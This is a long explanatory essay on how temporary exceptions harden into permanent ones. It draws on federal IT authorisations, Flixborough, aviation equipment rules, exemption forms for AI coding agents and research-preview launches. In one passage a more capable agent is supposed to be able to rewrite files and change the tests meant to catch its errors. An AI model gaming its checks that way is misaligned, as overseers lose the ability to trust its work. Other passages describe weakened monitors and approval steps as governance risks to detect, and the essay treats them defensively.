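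In April 2015 the agency's chief information officer signed a memo extending every authorisation that had expired or would expire by the end of September 2016. The agency said this was because it was modernising its computer infrastructure, Federal News Network reported. According to FedScoop's *Audit*, the agency soon scrapped the modernisation project, and the systems stayed where they were without a valid authorisation. The agency began a "sprint" to catch up in fiscal 2016. At the end of that year at least 18 major systems still lacked a valid authorisation, according to an audit summary on beSpacific.

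The memo was a decision, but it covered dozens of systems without a fresh assessment of any of them. If the agency's list had shown only end dates, it would have seemed up to date the next morning. A list used to find lapsed dates therefore also needs a column for the date of the last real assessment.

OPM was not the only agency running systems without valid authorisation. Federal News Network reported that auditors found 136 systems, some of them classified, running on expired authorisations at the Department of Homeland Security. *64 of DHS' National Security, Unclassified Systems Lack Authority to Operate* (Edwards, 2018) gives the count by the department's inspector general for fiscal 2017. These numbers don't measure harm. OPM's inspectors acknowledged that a system without a valid authorisation is not necessarily insecure, but considered it much more likely to contain undiscovered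 weaknesses.

### How to search

Given these cases, an organisation needs to run two searches. In the first, it looks for anything that somebody once marked as temporary. In the second, it lists every system that breaks one of today's rules and checks whether an exemption covers it. A system with no exemption is an exception that nobody granted, as Microsoft's test account may have been.

| What to look for | Where to look | What to ask |
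|---|---|---|
| Keys, passwords and access tokens without an expiry date | Password stores, login systems, settings files | When should someone have replaced this? |
| Test accounts and applications with access to live systems | Account directories, lists of application permissions | Would today's rules allow it? |
| Old switches and "temporary" code | Source code and its history | Has the event it was waiting for happened? |
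| Lapsed or extended waivers | Risk registers, task trackers, old memos | When did someone last assess the risk itself? |

Maipradit and colleagues list phrases in code comments that often mark a temporary arrangement, including "for now", "temporary fix", "workaround" and "remove after". Part of the follow-up can be automated. *FixMe* (2021) presents a program that tracks the problems mentioned in such comments and alerts developers when one has been solved.

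Each item then needs three dates.

1. The start is when the arrangement first appeared. The date of the last edit can mislead, since the re-sorting in Kubernetes would make years-old switches look new. If no record of the start survives, the oldest log or backup that contains the item gives a minimum age.
2. The last decision is when someone last looked at this particular item and chose to keep it. A blanket extension like OPM's doesn't count.
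3. The end is the date or event at which the arrangement should stop. If there isn't one, the entry should be "none", because a date invented afterwards would hide the omission.

A single age limit for everything works badly. A quarter of the removed switches in GitLab were gone within 22 days, compared with 210 days in Kubernetes, so a 90-day limit would flag most Kubernetes switches. A team can instead flag any switch that has lasted longer than three quarters of those the team has removed. For security keys and safety waivers, the original end date is a better standard, because an organisation that has always been slow to remove them would get too lenient a limit from its own record.

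Age is also a poor way to decide what to deal with first. Suppose the company with the billing archive finds four items:

- a six-year-old switch that changes the layout of invoices
- a key to the customer database, two years overdue for replacement
- a waiver from a log-keeping rule that lapsed four months ago
- a month-old test account that can alter live billing records and needs only a password

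It makes more sense to sort the exceptions by the damage each could do, then by how easily someone could cause it, and to use age only to break ties. The test account then comes first and the key second. The waiver is third because missing logs would make any intrusion harder to investigate, and the switch can wait for the next cleanup. Sorting by age would put the switch first and the test account last.

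The company can disable the test account before finding out who created it, because disabling it takes minutes and is easy to undo. Replacing the key needs more planning, because live services may depend on it. Long disuse alone does not justify removing an account, since an emergency account should be idle most of the time.

### Searching AI systems

Of the studies above, only Selvanayagam and colleagues' covers AI projects, and it measures code comments rather than agent permissions. The same search should work for AI systems with some changes.

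**Evaluation environments.** Testers may run a model with its monitors or refusals turned off, in an environment meant to be closed. Reviewers should list every such environment, its last scheduled test and the credentials inside it. An environment still running after its last test may have nobody watching it. Settings files only describe what an environment should be able to reach, so a reviewer should also try to connect from inside it to the internet and to the company's live systems.

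**Shared agent credentials.** If five agents share a key, the key stays in use even after four of their projects have ended, so its date of last use doesn't show which agents still need access. Giving each agent its own key solves this, because the unneeded keys soon stop being used. It also lets the company end one agent's access without stopping the other four.

**Allow-lists** are lists of commands, websites or tools that an agent may use without asking. People tend to add entries during a job, when a permission prompt is holding them up. Comparing the list with the agent's logs shows which entries the agent no longer uses. Broad entries need more attention than old ones. If an entry permits everything a tool can do, and the supplier adds a function that sends files to other people, the agent can use that function without asking, even though nobody has changed the list.

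For each **preview feature**, the search should record who switched it on, for what trial, and the maker's label and terms then and now. A trial may have ended months ago while the setting stayed on, as can happen with Anthropic's fast mode. If a feature has since become generally available, the customer still needs to decide whether to use it, because the maker's new label doesn't show that the feature suits the customer's data.

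AI systems also need a fourth date, that of the last change to the model or its tools. An exemption granted before that change may need to be reassessed even if it doesn't expire for months.

### What the search misses

Searching the settings won't reveal some exceptions, because they arise through the practical drift that Snook described. For example, a manager tells a team that it needn't wait for the second reviewer this month, and the team never goes back to waiting. An approval prompt is still on, but the person answering it clicks "yes" every time. A monitor sends alerts to a mailbox that nobody has opened since a colleague left.

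Logs can expose some unreviewed exceptions. If one person approved 400 requests in an afternoon, most within two seconds, the approval step has stopped working, even if the settings still require it. To find the other exceptions, someone has to watch the work or ask the people who do it. Asking "What do new colleagues get wrong because the manual is out of date?" is likely to get a franker answer than "Which rules do you break?" Staff will also hide exceptions if they are punished for admitting to them, so an amnesty for anything they report during the search may help more than another scan of the logs.

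Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many exceptions both missed. Suppose a scan of settings finds 60 exceptions and interviews find 40, with 24 on both lists. The scan caught 24 of the 40 exceptions from the interviews, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all exceptions, there are about 60 / 0.6 = 100 in total. The two searches together found 76, so about 24 are still missing.

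Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that an exception on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. The best-known exceptions tend to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Twenty-four is therefore better read as a minimum. It also leaves out any exception that neither method could have found, such as a spoken permission that everyone involved now thinks of as the rule.

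## Writing an exemption so that it can end

When a search finds an exemption with no owner or end date, usually whoever granted it never wrote them down. Both are easier to get at the start, while the person requesting the exemption still has a reason to fill in a form. Chemical plants and airlines have written rules for temporary departures from a safe design, and an explosion in England in 1974 shows what such rules need to cover.

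### The temporary pipe at Flixborough

The Nypro factory at Flixborough made a raw material for nylon. In one section, hot cyclohexane, a liquid about as dangerous as petrol, flowed under pressure through a chain of six reactors. On 27 March 1974 staff found Reactor 5 leaking, and the next morning they found a crack about six feet long. According to the official inquiry, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), managers met that day and decided to remove Reactor 5, connect Reactors 4 and 6 with a bypass pipe and restart.

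An earlier makeshift fix had caused the crack. Staff had sprayed cooling water on small leaks to dilute them, and nitrates in the water had corroded the steel. Mundy (2024), in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, notes that few people in 1974 appreciated the need for what engineers now call management of change, a formal review before anyone modifies a plant. The managers saw the bypass as a routine plumbing job. The post of works engineer was vacant, and no mechanical engineer on site had the qualifications and authority to insist on more.

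The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Because the reactors stood at different heights, the bypass also needed two bends. Staff checked that a straight 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and withstand the pressure, but did no calculations for the bent one. Their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. They tested for leaks at just above working pressure, below the pressure at which the safety valves would open. The Department of Employment found that a test to the British Standard would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster.

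The plant restarted on 1 April and ran for two months. People often glanced at the bypass, but nobody inspected it closely. On 1 June, during a restart after another repair, the bypass was exposed to more severe pressure and temperature than before, though still within what careful operators might allow. It broke, and the escaping cyclohexane exploded, killing 28 people and injuring 36 others on the site. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* recounts that the inquiry spent much of its time on other explanations because the two months without a failure had seemed so reassuring.

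The inquiry's list of the managers' decisions includes no date for removing the pipe. But a date alone might not have helped, since a 90-day limit would have expired a month after the pipe failed. The bypass also lacked approval by a competent person, a proper test, adequate supports and a limit on the conditions it could face.

Before any change, the current US rule for highly hazardous chemicals, reproduced by eCFR, requires a plant's procedures to address the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the changes to operating procedures, the time it needs and who must authorise it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns in its guidance that without a monitored time limit, temporary changes "may tend to become permanent". OSHA also expects the plant to make sure that equipment and procedures have returned to their original condition when a temporary change ends.

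### Flying with broken equipment

An airliner may fly with broken equipment if that equipment is on the airline's minimum equipment list, which the regulator approves in advance. Any other equipment that affects airworthiness must work. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) sets out four repair categories.

| Category | Time allowed for the repair | Extension the airline can approve itself |
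|---|---|---|
| A | Set for each item, for example in days, flights or hours | None |
| B | 3 calendar days | One, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 calendar days | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 calendar days | None |

In categories B, C and D, the day of discovery doesn't count towards the time allowed for repair. If a mechanic records a category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January to repair it. An airline that extends a deadline should tell the FAA within 24 hours. It needs the FAA's approval for a second extension, or for any extension in category A or D. An airline that abuses its right to approve its own extensions can lose that right.

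Once the time is up, the aircraft may not fly until the airline has made the repair. This is a strong expiry rule because the company that can fix the problem loses the use of the aircraft if it misses the deadline. When an AI exemption is forgotten, the team that does nothing usually keeps the convenience of the exemption.

The list also means that a crew with passengers waiting doesn't have to invent the terms, because specialists have already decided which items can wait and on what conditions. An aircraft that won't fly at night may not need a working landing light. The conditions must be specific, so the FAA does not let an airline write "as required by" the regulations. An acceptable entry for one distance-measuring instrument is that the flight stays below about 24,000 feet.

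### The fields of a grant

A written exemption needs the five parts of any provisional decision, from scope to expiry rule. It also needs entries for the rule it waives, the protections that replace that rule, who approved the exemption, and what evidence would justify renewing it.

The rule entry should quote the rule's exact wording so that the next reviewer can go back to the original requirement. The scope should name the people, systems and actions covered, and anything left out is not covered, as with an airline's list. The phrase "where appropriate" is useless here, like "as required by" in aviation.

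A substitute protection does the waived rule's job during the exemption, so to choose one, the writer has to ask what the rule was there to prevent. The protection must be in place before the exemption starts. At Flixborough an engineer sketched supports for the bypass, but nobody installed them and he didn't insist. In aviation, when a listed item requires a maintenance procedure, someone must complete it before the aircraft flies.

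The owner and the approver should be different people, because the owner usually wants the exemption. Under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.MLR.105(f) Minimum equipment list*, British airlines should give the regulator the name and position of whoever controls their repair extensions, and the people who authorise the extensions should have suitable training. Each role also needs a deputy. One lesson of Flixborough was to take special care with decisions that the holder of a vacant post would normally make.

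An exemption should expire without anyone having to remember it. The FAA sets end dates this way for some of its own documents. Its *Revised Minimum Equipment List (MEL) LOA D095 and LOA D195 Templates* (2025) took effect on 9 August 2025 and lists a cancellation date of 9 August 2026. If an exemption turned off a safeguard, someone should also test that the safeguard is back on after the exemption expires.

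The approver should set the evidence for renewal before the start, because by the end date "no problems so far" will sound like enough.

### Choosing an end condition

An exemption can end on a date, after a certain amount of use, at an event, or when the model or its tools change.

| End condition | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Date | An exemption that everyone has forgotten | A sharp rise in use before the date |
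| Cap on use | More exposure than the approver accepted | An exemption so little used that it never reaches the cap |
| Event | A reason that has gone away | An event that never happens, or that nobody notices |
| Change of model or tools | A system that differs from the one the approver assessed | New kinds of work given to the same model |

An event is the riskiest of these to use alone, because it may never happen. At the US personnel agency OPM, an exemption that ran "until modernisation is complete" would never have ended, because the agency scrapped the project. A cap needs a reliable counter. A condition about the model needs a way to tell which version is running, which can be hard if the supplier updates it without notice.

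Every exemption should therefore have an end date, because a date is the only one of the four that is certain to arrive. The others can end the exemption sooner. None of them would have covered Flixborough, where the same pipe failed under harsher conditions, so the scope should also state operating limits. For an AI agent, these might be the largest change it may make at once or the kinds of data it may access. Exceeding a limit should suspend the exemption.

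### Why a new model needs a new grant

When a more capable model inherits the permissions of the one it replaces, those permissions allow it to do more, even though it may well make fewer mistakes. A weak model with write access to a company's code might manage only small edits. A stronger one could rewrite a dozen files, change the tests meant to catch its errors and alter how the software reaches customers.

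The substitute protections can also weaken. A colleague who checks a 30-line change in four minutes can't check a 3,000-line change in the same time. A restriction that the old model never found a way around may not stop the new one. People also give a better model harder tasks, so its record on the old ones is less useful for judging what it does now. The Department of Employment saw a similar problem in the chemical industry, where experience kept making plants safer, but new processes and larger scale offset some of the gain.

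Aviation ties permission to the type of aircraft. An airline that wants relief for equipment not yet on the master list for its aircraft type must describe the effect of flying without it, the next most critical failure and the extra work for the crew. The FAA's *N 8900.625* acknowledges that people had misapplied this process to equipment added through design changes. In April 2018 the agency issued an interim deviation, itself a temporary exemption, to deal with items that nobody had evaluated, and then extended it until November 2019.

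When a supplier releases a new model, the company can adopt it at once under the ordinary rule, with its approval prompts on. Only the exemption has to wait for another month's trial. Suppliers release new versions often, and if every switch had to wait for a trial, teams might keep using an old model that is less safe. To shorten the wait for the exemption, the owner can rerun a fixed set of past tasks, including the hardest, and the approver can decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

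The US chemical rule requires no review for a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a part for an equivalent. Restarting the same version of a model is a replacement in kind, but switching to a new version is not, even if the product name stays the same.

### Twenty engineers, five repositories, 30 days

Suppose a software company lets a coding agent propose changes, but a person must approve each one before the agent writes it to a repository, the shared store for a program's code. The engineers are tired of waiting. The company would consider checking the changes afterwards if it could show, with 95% confidence, that the agent does something harmful in fewer than one run in 500. A run is one task, from the engineer's request until the agent stops. The company defines a harmful action as deleting work that nobody asked it to delete, exposing a password, disabling a test or writing outside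 the task. It grants this exemption:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule waived | "A person must approve every change before the agent writes it to a shared repository." |
| Reason | To find out whether checking afterwards is safe enough |
| Who and what | Twenty named engineers and five named repositories, none of them holding payment or login code; one model version with its present tools; no change over 500 lines |
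| Substitute protections | Hourly backups that the agent cannot reach; a person still approves every release to customers; a colleague other than the requester checks each run within two working days |
| Owner | The head of developer tools, with a named deputy |
| Approver | The head of security, with a named deputy |
| End condition | 30 March, 2,000 runs, the first harmful action, or any change to the model or its tools, whichever comes first |
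| Expiry rule | The agent's write key stops working and the approval step returns; the owner tests this the same day |
| Evidence for renewal | 1,500 comparable runs checked, with no harmful action |

The last entry comes from the rule of three, which gives 3 × 500 = 1,500 runs. The exact formula gives 1,497. The company should check before the trial that it can reach this number. The trial starts on 1 March and includes 22 working days, so each of the twenty engineers has to start about 3.4 runs a day. At four minutes each, the checks will take 100 hours, or five hours per engineer. At only one run per engineer per day, the company would get 440 runs in the month, and would need 75 working days, or nearly 70 engineers, to reach 1,500.

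The trial itself carries some risk. If the agent does harm in one run in 500, the company should expect about three harmful actions in 1,500 runs. The approver therefore has to be satisfied that the backups and the release check would make each one recoverable.

The test is also hard to pass. An agent that does harm in one run in 1,000, half the target rate, would complete 1,500 clean runs only 22% of the time. An agent that does harm in one run in 10,000 would pass 86% of the time. A failed trial means the company can't yet claim that the agent meets the target, though the agent may still meet it.

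The 1,500 runs also have to resemble the work the agent will do later. Spread evenly across the five repositories, they give 300 each, which on their own support a claim of only one in 100. If 1,300 of them come from one repository, the company has learned very little about the other four. Checkers also miss some harmful actions. If they notice 80%, 1,500 checked runs count as about 1,200, and the company needs 1,875 to make up the difference. It can estimate that percentage by planting a few known errors and counting how many the checkers find.

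Now suppose that by 30 March colleagues have checked only 400 runs, all of them clean. The upper bound on the rate of harmful runs is 3/400, or about one in 133. An agent with a rate of one in 500 would produce 400 clean runs about 45% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the agent is better than that. The write key stops working that evening, as the grant provides, and the next step depends on why so few runs were checked.

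- If the agent completed 1,500 runs and the checkers fell behind, they can go through the other 1,100 in the logs. That takes about 73 hours, and the agent doesn't need write access while they do it.
- If the agent completed only 400 runs, the owner can apply for a second trial to collect 1,100 more. The first 400 still count if the model, the tools and the kind of work stay the same.
- The owner can also ask the approver to accept the weaker claim. At 1,500 runs a month, one in 133 could mean about 11 harmful actions a month, compared with three at the original target. The approver should agree only if that would have been acceptable on the first day.

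Even one in 133 is too optimistic if the colleagues checked the shortest changes first, so they should pick runs at random whenever they can't check them all. The company could also have prevented the backlog by adding a condition to the grant that suspends write access whenever more than 150 runs, about two days' work, are waiting for a check.

### Short forms for small risks

A nine-field form is too long for most exemptions. An engineer who needs a permission for one afternoon, but would have to wait a week for it, may borrow a colleague's access instead. The company then has an exception that isn't on any list.

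Both industries have a lighter procedure for small matters. OSHA suggests that a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, provided the people affected hear about it. Airlines can run a separate programme for equipment and furnishings that have no effect on safety.

An exemption form for an AI agent could be one sentence: "Ana may let the agent install software without asking, on the test machine only, until 6 p.m. on Friday." This gives the rule, the scope, the owner and the end date. The system that records the form can switch the approval prompt back on when the exemption expires, and an approver can answer the request within the hour.

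It is hard to decide which cases are small. The managers at Flixborough thought they were dealing with plumbing, so the person asking for an exemption shouldn't be the one to decide. A fixed list works better. The company might require the full form for anything that touches customer data or a live system, turns off a monitor or a log, can't be undone within an hour, or lasts more than two weeks. A third request for the same short exemption should also require the full form, because by then either the need is permanent or the rule is wrong.

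Small exemptions can also add up. Airline supervisors review how many deferred repairs each aircraft has, and staff have to consider how one broken part affects another. A company can likewise count each agent's open exemptions and consider how they interact. Letting an agent install software may be harmless, and so may letting it reach the internet, but an agent with both permissions can download and run a stranger's program.

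For common requests, the company can go further and write the exemptions in advance, as airlines do. The security team sets the conditions once, and an engineer who meets them can start immediately. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, but engineers have much less reason to bypass the process. To check whether this is working, the company can compare its exemption records with its actual settings every few months. If it keeps finding exceptions that nobody requested, the form is probably still too slow.

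## Releasing a product as a research preview

When a company releases a product as a research preview, it exempts itself from having to meet the standards for a finished product before release. The conditions of this exemption are usually spread across contract terms, access lists and default settings, and they differ so much between providers that customers can learn little from the word "preview".

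### What the label changes for a customer

Some previews are tightly restricted. Under Microsoft's November 2026 terms for its cloud service Azure, customers may use an "early access" preview only for internal testing. They may not run it in live operations, process personal data with it or share it with anyone else. Others are open to almost everyone. In November 2025 Google released its model Gemini 3 Pro "in preview" across a range of its products. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu invited people to use it in their daily lives. The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform* described the launch as general availability for everyone in the Gemini app.

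Rules against production use can also weaken over time. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025) barred customers from using these previews for commercial or production purposes, or showing their output to third parties, without Google's written permission. By April 2026, Google Cloud had exempted 12 models on its main platform for business customers. By September, the list had grown to 15 models and a research tool, including all of the original 12. Google Cloud gives no reason or end date for any of these exemptions. One covers Gemini 3 Pro, a preview that Google's developer page *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* marks as shut down. The exempted models also remain under Google's general terms for unfinished products, so customers are allowed to use them commercially without getting the terms of a finished product.

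Early-release terms move other risks to the customer. OpenAI does not warrant that customers' content in a beta service will be secure or won't be lost. Its customers may normally cancel when an update makes a service materially less useful, but that right excludes beta features. Microsoft promises to defend many customers against copyright claims over AI output, but not for early access previews. According to a reseller's copy of its cloud contract, Microsoft may also provide previews without customer support and with weaker security and privacy commitments.

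Releasing a model as a preview also shifts some safety work to the customer. Microsoft warns Azure customers that some preview models may be more likely to produce harmful content and that users may get around their refusals more easily. It expects customers to take appropriate precautions. A customer who plans to release a preview model to the public therefore has to budget for testing and filtering that the maker may not have finished.

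Microsoft tells customers of its online services that "preview" refers to how ready a model is, not by itself to how the model handles data. Data handling depends on the model and on who runs it. If Microsoft hosts a preview model, its usual data terms apply. If an independent provider runs the model, that provider's terms may apply, and data may leave the customer's region.

For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the preview label has little to do with data retention. The model is a preview in Microsoft 365 Copilot, whereas GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, announced it as generally available in its own coding assistant. The model requires data retention in both products. Topedia's *New Microsoft 365 Admin setting to control AI Models in Preview* quotes Anthropic's rule of keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform, for this model and others of similar ability. Under Anthropic's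 terms, the rule overrides any earlier agreement not to keep a customer's data. A customer with such an agreement could easily miss this if it checked only whether the model had left preview.

### Settings that are off until someone acts

Microsoft sorts the AI models in its online services into four release types: experimental, preview, generally available and default. It advises customers to use experimental and preview models only for testing, and warns that it may change or remove them without notice. Some preview models are off until an administrator turns them on, either for the whole organisation or only for selected people. These include models whose provider keeps customer data, such as Fable 5, and certain models that Microsoft hosts itself.

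Keeping a model off by default suits a provisional arrangement, because nobody in the organisation can use the model until a particular person decides to allow it. That person can record the reason, the group that gets access and an end date at the same time. GitHub keeps Fable 5 off for business customers until an administrator enables it, even though the model is generally available there.

An "off" setting can also be temporary. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) announced a setting for models that OpenAI runs on its own computers. The setting was off when it appeared on 9 July 2026, but was due to turn on automatically on 24 July for every eligible customer whose administrator had done nothing. An administrator who was away for those two weeks could have returned to find that their company had accepted OpenAI as a new processor of its data.

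Microsoft had used a similar default for Anthropic's models. PUPUWEB's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences* reposted a notice that most commercial customers would find the new setting already on when it appeared in December 2025, a month before it took effect. It was off for customers in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) warned that sending data to Anthropic's data centres might break some customers' legal or internal rules. Both changes show why a customer should record the provider's default and the date it changes, although neither concerned a preview label.

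A company can also change only a product's label. In July 2026 Google began renaming "Gemini Alpha" to "Gemini Beta" in its office software but kept the same terms of service and administrator controls (Google, 2026).

### ChatGPT's open-ended preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT*, the company said it wanted feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote convincing but wrong answers and sometimes followed harmful instructions. The only limit it stated was that free use applied to the preview period. It set no end date for the preview and no cap on the number of users. A million people signed up within five days.

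On 1 February 2023 OpenAI announced a paid version of ChatGPT at $20 a month alongside the free one, citing feedback from millions of people and the professional uses they had found. The free version's page still carried the label "Free Research Preview" in mid-2023, and it is unclear exactly when OpenAI dropped it. By November the company was reporting 100 million weekly users.

On the five questions, the label was temporary but had no stated end point. The record doesn't show who decided that the preview was over, or on what evidence. OpenAI published a system card in March 2023, but it covered GPT-4, the newer model offered to subscribers. This is too little evidence to classify the case as hardening.

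Wide use did reveal faults. On 20 March 2023 a bug in a software library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the bug. Later that month Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data and gave it until 30 April to make changes. The preview itself had no deadline. OpenAI blocked access in Italy, added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and reopened the service there on 28 April, five months after launch.

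### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental", on 25 March 2025, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google presented it as more capable than its rivals but published no model card with it. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the card was missing because the release was experimental.

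Critics accused Google of breaking its promises. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) recounts that Google agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish safety reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current best models. Google made similar commitments to the G7 countries later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It replied to the critics that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

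Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Bankston saw two possible explanations for the card's gaps: Google had not finished its safety tests, or it now withheld the results until a model had reached all its users. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

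In August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay a breach of trust in an open letter. PauseAI (2025) published the letter and argued in it that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not release Google from its safety obligations. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name its outside testers. Google told Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*) that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

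The critics have the better argument about the label. The White House promise depended on how powerful a model was and whether its release was public, and a model that anyone can use is public whatever its maker calls it. Their argument about the tests is weaker. Google maintained throughout that it had tested the model, and Bankston based the suggestion that the tests were unfinished on the missing results. At least as Nolan and Kahn describe them, the promises also set no deadline for publication, so a late report may have met their wording while defeating much of their purpose.

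Google's timetable caused part of the problem. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised to publish a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google controlled that date, and the public was already using the model. In the April version of the card, Google also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", but it dropped that promise from the introduction when it updated the card on 9 May. A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the public first got access.

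Google has since documented its previews earlier, which shows that a preview label doesn't prevent a company from publishing on time. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) dates from November 2025, the month the model was released, and promises more information than earlier cards. That month, Google published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Stack's article on the launch already linked to the report. Google also held back Deep Think, a stronger reasoning mode, until safety testers had tried it.

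The amount of detail still varies. After Google published its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, a reviewer complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the company had run its tests for severe risks but published only a short summary of them. Google published much more about its next major release, Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026 it gave the model only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders, and Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that wider access would follow further testing. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, runs to more than 90 pages and covers outside testing, resistance to jailbreaks and the risk of losing control of the model.

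### From Mythos Preview to a public model

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public from the start. In April 2026 the company judged that the model was a leap forward in hacking, and offered it to selected organisations to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that more than 40 organisations had access and listed Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business among the partners.

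On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company had added safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. It also introduced the 30-day data retention to look for misuse.

Anthropic therefore let more people use a model of this class but limited what the public could do with it. The public received a different model under different conditions, so Mythos Preview did not simply become permanent. The original reason for the restriction, Mythos Preview's hacking ability, was also specific enough for outsiders to examine. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear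 practical gain in finding them.

That review supports the decision to restrict the model in April, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards were good enough by June, which was the question that mattered for the public release. Showing that would take evidence about the safeguards, such as how often skilled attackers get past them and how many harmless requests they divert.

### Tesla's long beta

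Tesla widened access to a preview of its driver-assistance software in stages over two years. In October 2020 it gave "Full Self-Driving Beta" to a small group of owners. The software could steer, brake and turn on city streets, but the driver had to supervise it constantly. In 2021 Tesla began admitting more owners whose driving scored highly enough on an automatic rating, and it gradually lowered the required score. In November 2022 it dropped the requirement and opened the beta to anyone in North America who had bought the package and asked for it. Elon Musk, the chief executive, congratulated the team on "a major milestone". By then the package cost $15,000 in the United States.

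In February 2022, when only the smaller group had the beta, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because the software could roll them slowly through stop signs, and it disabled that function. A year later, after the beta had opened to all buyers, it recalled 362,758 cars. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had found that the software could go straight from a turn-only lane, enter a junction without stopping fully at a stop sign, or respond too slowly to a change in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but agreed to fix the software with an over-the-air update. Tesla knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related, and of no injuries or deaths.

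Two months after the recall, Tesla's impact report for 2022 put the crash rate with the beta in use at about 0.3 per million miles, well below the US average. The comparison can't show how safe the software was by itself, because drivers were supervising it and the cars were much newer than the national fleet. Tesla also published the figure after it had removed the limit on who could use the beta.

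In March 2024 Tesla replaced "Beta" with "(Supervised)" in the name of its Full Self-Driving software. The new name described the driver's duty more accurately but did not change it. Tesla had contained the risk by screening drivers, but it had ended that screening 16 months before the name change.

### The launches side by side

| Label | Original limits | When they fell | Announced reason | Published evidence |
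|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, "research preview" | Free of charge; no cap or end date | Paid plan added February 2023; label gone some time after mid-2023 | User feedback and professional uses | Known faults listed at launch; system card for GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, "experimental", later "preview" | Limited features and usage | Free to all within days of 25 March 2025; generally available June 2025 | To get the model to more people quickly | Six-page card on 16 April; longer report in late June |
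| Claude Mythos Preview | More than 40 selected organisations | 9 June 2026, for another model of the same class | New safeguards | Epoch AI's review of the hacking ability, June 2026 |
| Tesla "Full Self-Driving Beta" | Small group, then drivers with high scores | Screening ended November 2022; "Beta" dropped March 2024 | "A major milestone" | Crash rate published April 2023 |

The announcements of all four name the company, and sometimes an executive, but not the evidence a reviewer had to see before lifting the limit. Anthropic came closest to a clear account with Mythos, because it gave a reason for the restriction and then described the safeguards it had added.

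### What a small preview can find

The argument for previews is that they reveal faults too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000. If its maker tests 10,000 conversations before release, it has less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault. A preview with 1,000 invited users who each hold ten conversations a day produces 300,000 conversations in a month. The fault will appear three times on average, with a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

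If the company opens the preview to ten million people who use it just as much, the fault appears about once every minute and a half. The company may learn of it within a day, but if a repair takes a week, about 7,000 people will have received the dangerous answer by then. In the small preview, a week's delay means 0.7 such answers on average. With the wider release, the company learns of the fault a few weeks earlier but exposes ten thousand times as many people to it.

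A much rarer fault, one that occurs once in ten million conversations, has only a 3% chance of appearing in the small preview, so an invited group of that size cannot rule it out. Only wide use will find the rarest faults, which is a good reason to widen access in steps. The calculation also assumes that someone recognises the fault and reports it. Users notice a crash at once, but a wrong answer that sounds right may go unreported for months.

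Invited users may also differ from the public. Forty security teams will test a model's hacking skills thoroughly, but they'll learn little about how it responds to a lonely teenager. Tesla's early drivers had good safety scores, so the beta's early record couldn't show how worse drivers would supervise it.

The objection to previews is that a company can label a product as early and still release it as widely as a finished one, without the checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most direct example, because Google used the label to explain why the model card was missing while the model was free to everyone. There is no public evidence that the missing card led to harm, but outsiders could not judge the risk during those three weeks. Tesla's beta supports the objection from November 2022, when the company widened access even though a recall had already shown faults at stop signs. Before that, the beta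 supports the case for a small preview, because the first recall involved about a seventh as many cars as the second.

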